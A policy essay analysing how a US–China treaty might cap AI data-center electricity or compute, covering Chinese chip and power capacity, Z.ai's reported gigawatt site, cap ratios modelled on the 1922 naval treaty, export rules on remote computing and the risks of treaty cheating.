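One test of the claim is what China would need to match the 31 million H100-equivalents that the United States has on the earlier estimate. Using Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, China would need about 57 GW of IT load, or 74 GW with cooling. That is 6% of its average electricity use, and the country's generation grows by that much in about 16 months. It would also need 39 million Ascend 910C chips, which would take Huawei 26 years to make at its 2026 rate. On these numbers, the claim holds by a very wide margin, at least for the country as a whole.

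The industry report forecasts tight supply in some regions in summer, so a data center that has to be near users in Shanghai or Shenzhen may have to wait for power. Training does not have to be near users, so operators can build in regions with plenty of generation, as Huawei did at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The government plans to raise the power that provinces can lend each other from 80 GW to 120 GW by 2030, and west-to-east transmission capacity from 340 GW to over 420 GW. The power-system plan also calls for officials to plan computing and power projects together.

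The same plan encourages renewable plants to supply data centers over direct lines, without connecting to the public grid. Some new sites would therefore not appear in Chinese grid companies' records.

Chinese local governments have also made inefficient chips cheaper to run. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used domestic chips. A Huawei system needs 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same rated compute, so at half price its power bill would be 15% higher than Nvidia's at full price. Under a power cap, the subsidy wouldn't help an operator that had reached its limit, because it couldn't buy more electricity at any price. Its Huawei systems would provide about 43% as much rated compute as Nvidia's would with the same power.

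Money for new data centers does not seem to be the main obstacle either. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026) reports that Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on AI data centers, with at least 80% of the technology from Chinese suppliers. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the plan would pay for about 8 GW, more than all of China's AI chips use now. But SMIC's most advanced stable production line already runs at over 93% of capacity, and memory is scarce.

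### The gigawatt site of Z.ai

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had finished a 1 GW data center that used only Chinese chips. If a Chinese company could equip a data center of that size with domestic chips, the shortage would be less severe than it looks.

The report had one unnamed source, who said only part of the site was running and did not disclose its location, cost or chip supplier. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) also relied on unnamed people, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The two reports may have the same origin. Z.ai's shares rose 37% that day, after losing more than 40% in the week before, so anyone holding them stood to gain from the news.

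Huawei's chip output and Z.ai's reported clusters suggest that the building would be mostly empty. If the gigawatt is facility power and the PUE is 1.3, filling the site would take about 530,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is nearly two-thirds of Huawei's total AI chip shipments for 2025, which Tom's Hardware puts at around 812,000. Bloomberg's source also said that Z.ai has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs uses about 19 MW with cooling, so reaching a gigawatt would take more than fifty of them.

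A data center with enough cooling for 1 GW might draw only 100 MW, which would be a problem for inspectors because the state could use the remaining capacity whenever more chips arrived. A capacity limit would count the full 1 GW, half of a 2 GW national allowance, so a Chinese negotiator would probably prefer a limit on power draw, which would count only the 100 MW.

### What slows American data centers

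American developers have the chips but often have to wait for the electricity to run them. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) identify grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as the tightening constraints. In their financial model of data centers in different countries, how quickly a site starts running matters more than the price of its electricity. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100 MW American site more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. Doubling the site's electricity price costs less.

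The result explains why developers generate power on site. A gas turbine that makes expensive electricity is still a good investment if it lets the chips start running a year earlier, as xAI's turbines did at Colossus. The figures come from a model with many assumptions, but the reasoning holds as long as chips lose value quickly and cost far more than the electricity they use.

It also shows that China gains more from connecting large sites quickly than from cheap electricity, which is a smaller advantage than people often assume. The United States ranks near the top of the countries Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compared because its large projects are fast too. In their model, it would fall to fifth if those projects took a year longer.

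### What each government would give up

Neither government appears to have published a position on a power cap, so what follows is inference from what each side has and lacks.

If both governments expected a low limit, the United States should prefer a cap on power and China a cap on compute. A power cap low enough to bind both states would take away China's main advantage, its ability to add 56 GW a year, while the United States would still benefit from its more efficient chips and from each new generation of them. Under a compute cap, the United States could use its better chips only to save electricity, not to get ahead, and China could make up for its weaker chips by running more of them on its plentiful power.

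The choice of unit matters less when the limit is high. Under a 10 GW cap, the United States would lose 13 million H100-equivalents and China would lose none, as the earlier comparison of equal caps showed. China could accept such a treaty in either unit. The United States would give up nearly half of its lead in return for a limit that China might not reach for a couple of years.

Timing also affects what each side would accept. China's chip shortage may ease as its factories and memory makers improve, and a power cap signed now would make that progress less valuable. The United States, by contrast, has a large lead that it could lose. In most arms control, the leading side prefers to freeze the balance, while the side that is catching up prefers to wait.

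A power cap would also interfere with China's policy of replacing American chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy with a license, because it was building up its own suppliers (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A megawatt would yield less compute with domestic chips than with H200s, so the cap would pressure Chinese companies to buy American chips.

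Beijing's strongest reason to prefer a power cap anyway is secrecy. Unlike a compute limit, a power cap would not require China to list its smuggled chips. Chinese negotiators might accept less computing capacity in exchange for less intrusive verification. American companies would have similar reasons to keep inspectors away from their hardware, though they have no smuggled chips to hide.

### Equality, existing capacity or a ratio

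The parties could set equal caps, set them in proportion to what each state has now, or agree on some other ratio. The table shows four possibilities with the American cap fixed at 2 GW of IT load. It uses the earlier estimates of the two fleets and assumes each state keeps its most efficient chips running.

| Basis for the caps | American cap | Chinese cap | American compute (H100-equivalents) | Chinese compute (H100-equivalents) | American advantage |
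|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of existing power | 2 GW | 0.5 GW | 3.9 million | 0.5 million | 7.5 times |
| 5 to 3 | 2 GW | 1.2 GW | 3.9 million | 0.9 million | 4.3 times |
| Equal | 2 GW | 2 GW | 3.9 million | 1.3 million | 2.9 times |
| 1 to 2.3 | 2 GW | 4.6 GW | 3.9 million | 2.3 million | 1.7 times |

Caps based on existing capacity would be the easiest for American companies to accept, since every state would cut by the same percentage. China would reject them because they reward whoever built first, the same objection developing countries raise in climate talks. Such caps would also give both states a reason to build as much as possible before the baseline date. China might build more half-empty sites like Z.ai's, and the treaty would have to define whether a building without chips counts.

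Equal caps are the easiest to defend in public because each leader can tell voters or the party that the other side got no more. Most people would notice the identical caps but not the 2.9-fold difference in compute they allow. That would suit Washington, but critics in Beijing could easily attack the difference.

The last row would offset the rated gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's systems. The United States would still be ahead, because its newest chips are more efficient than the GB200 and many of China's are less efficient than the CloudMatrix's. Whatever the merits of these limits, getting the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the Senate looks close to impossible. An American president would have to ask for more than twice as many megawatts for China as for the United States, and defend the request with technical estimates that the public can't check and that go out of date with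 each generation of chips.

The 5 to 3 ratio comes from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States and Britain each accepted a limit of 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan accepted 315,000. Japan had asked for 70% of the American figure, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew Japan would settle for 60%. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the United States and Britain agreed to build no new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands.

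Limits on tonnage had some of the same weaknesses as limits on megawatts. The negotiators had to define a "standard" ton that left out fuel, much as a power treaty would have to decide whether cooling counts. The treaty limited each nation's total tonnage and capped each ship at 35,000 tons. Designers responded by getting more fighting power out of every ton, and the navies shifted their competition to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Some of the later Italian and Japanese cruisers were well over their 10,000-ton limit.

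Japanese nationalists treated the ratio as a humiliation. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later. The treaty still stopped a very expensive battleship race for over a decade, and a power treaty that lasted as long might count as a success. But the resentment in Japan came from the unequal number itself, which was easy for everyone to understand, and China would have the same complaint about any cap lower than America's.

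In 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, proposed restricting chip exports so that China's total AI computing stayed at no more than 10% of America's. On the estimates used here, China has about 9% now, so his proposal would roughly freeze the present balance. A treaty with the same ratio that capped the United States at 3.9 million H100-equivalents would allow China 390,000, which it could run on about 0.7 GW of CloudMatrix systems. It is hard to see what would persuade Beijing to sign such a treaty.

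### What the two governments have agreed

US-China talks so far have been about accidents and human control. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. China's Foreign Ministry described the agreement as a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

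A power treaty would require far more reporting than the planned US-China AI incident channel, and even the channel would take preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

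Before the next summit, Bessent said the United States also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

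Trump told NBC that he and Xi also wanted at least minimal safeguards. Asked what those would be, he said the two leaders had not discussed definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. None of these agreements limits chips, computing or electricity.

Chinese officials have been even more general. The state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI.

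The power-system plan gives a better idea of what the Chinese government wants from electricity. It calls for using power to strengthen computing and computing to promote the power industry, and for total generating capacity to grow from 3,890 GW to 5,400 GW by 2030. Officials who have spent years matching data centers to new power plants would probably see a megawatt cap as a limit on their own industrial policy, although the plan is not a negotiating position.

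### The American rule on rented computing

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released a rule on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It took effect on November 19, the day the two leaders met. Exporters now need a license to send advanced American chips to any data center in the world that will give companies based in China access to more than a set amount of computing. Operators already above that amount have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

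The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 15,824 (989 × 16), so the threshold equals 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750. Multiplying by bit length reduces the dispute over number formats, because a chip that runs twice as fast with numbers half as long gets the same score in both formats.

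American officials thus chose to count computing power when they wrote a rule, and they set the limit far below what measuring electricity use could enforce. GB200 racks with the computing power of 758 H100s use about 0.6 MW, while satellites reliably find only data centers above 10 MW. The rule instead requires exporters to find out who owns the foreign data center's customers, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign they have to resolve before shipping.

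Some of its details would be useful in a treaty. The threshold applies to "linked data centers" that share work as well as to single sites, which stops an operator from splitting a cluster to stay below it (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). It also covers chips already installed if the operator later starts renting them to Chinese companies. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, which would give a third country the two records that inspectors would most want to compare.

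The rule could reduce the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, and so narrow one of the largest gaps in a cap based on location. It will also make Beijing less willing to negotiate. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A Chinese official could fairly ask why China should accept a limit on electricity, the one input Washington can't restrict, while Washington keeps tightening chip restrictions.

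### Skeptics and the risk of cheating

Chris McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations analyst whose forecasts of Huawei's production appeared earlier, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations can support. According to VOA, he argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. He still thinks talks can help both governments understand the risks.

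Other skeptics expect China to sign a treaty and break it, and they can point to its record on export controls. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei got around American sanctions by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. They also describe Samsung memory that reaches China attached to cheap chips, probably with solder so weak that the buyer can easily remove the memory. Skeptics can also point to the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people.

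The smuggling shows that Chinese companies are good at hiding where chips go, which matters for any inventory. It is weaker evidence about whether China would comply with a treaty, since China never agreed to the American export rules and regards them as illegitimate. The Soviet case is a closer comparison, but the biological weapons treaty had no inspections. Chinese officials also have grounds to distrust the United States, which could tighten its chip controls again after China had given up its advantage in electricity.

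The importance of cheating depends on the treaty's purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could, with difficulty, hide up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Under equal caps of 2 GW, the hidden chips would add about 8% to China's computing power and barely change the American lead. But if the treaty was meant to prevent training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, those chips could complete a run of that size in about seven hours at 40% utilization.
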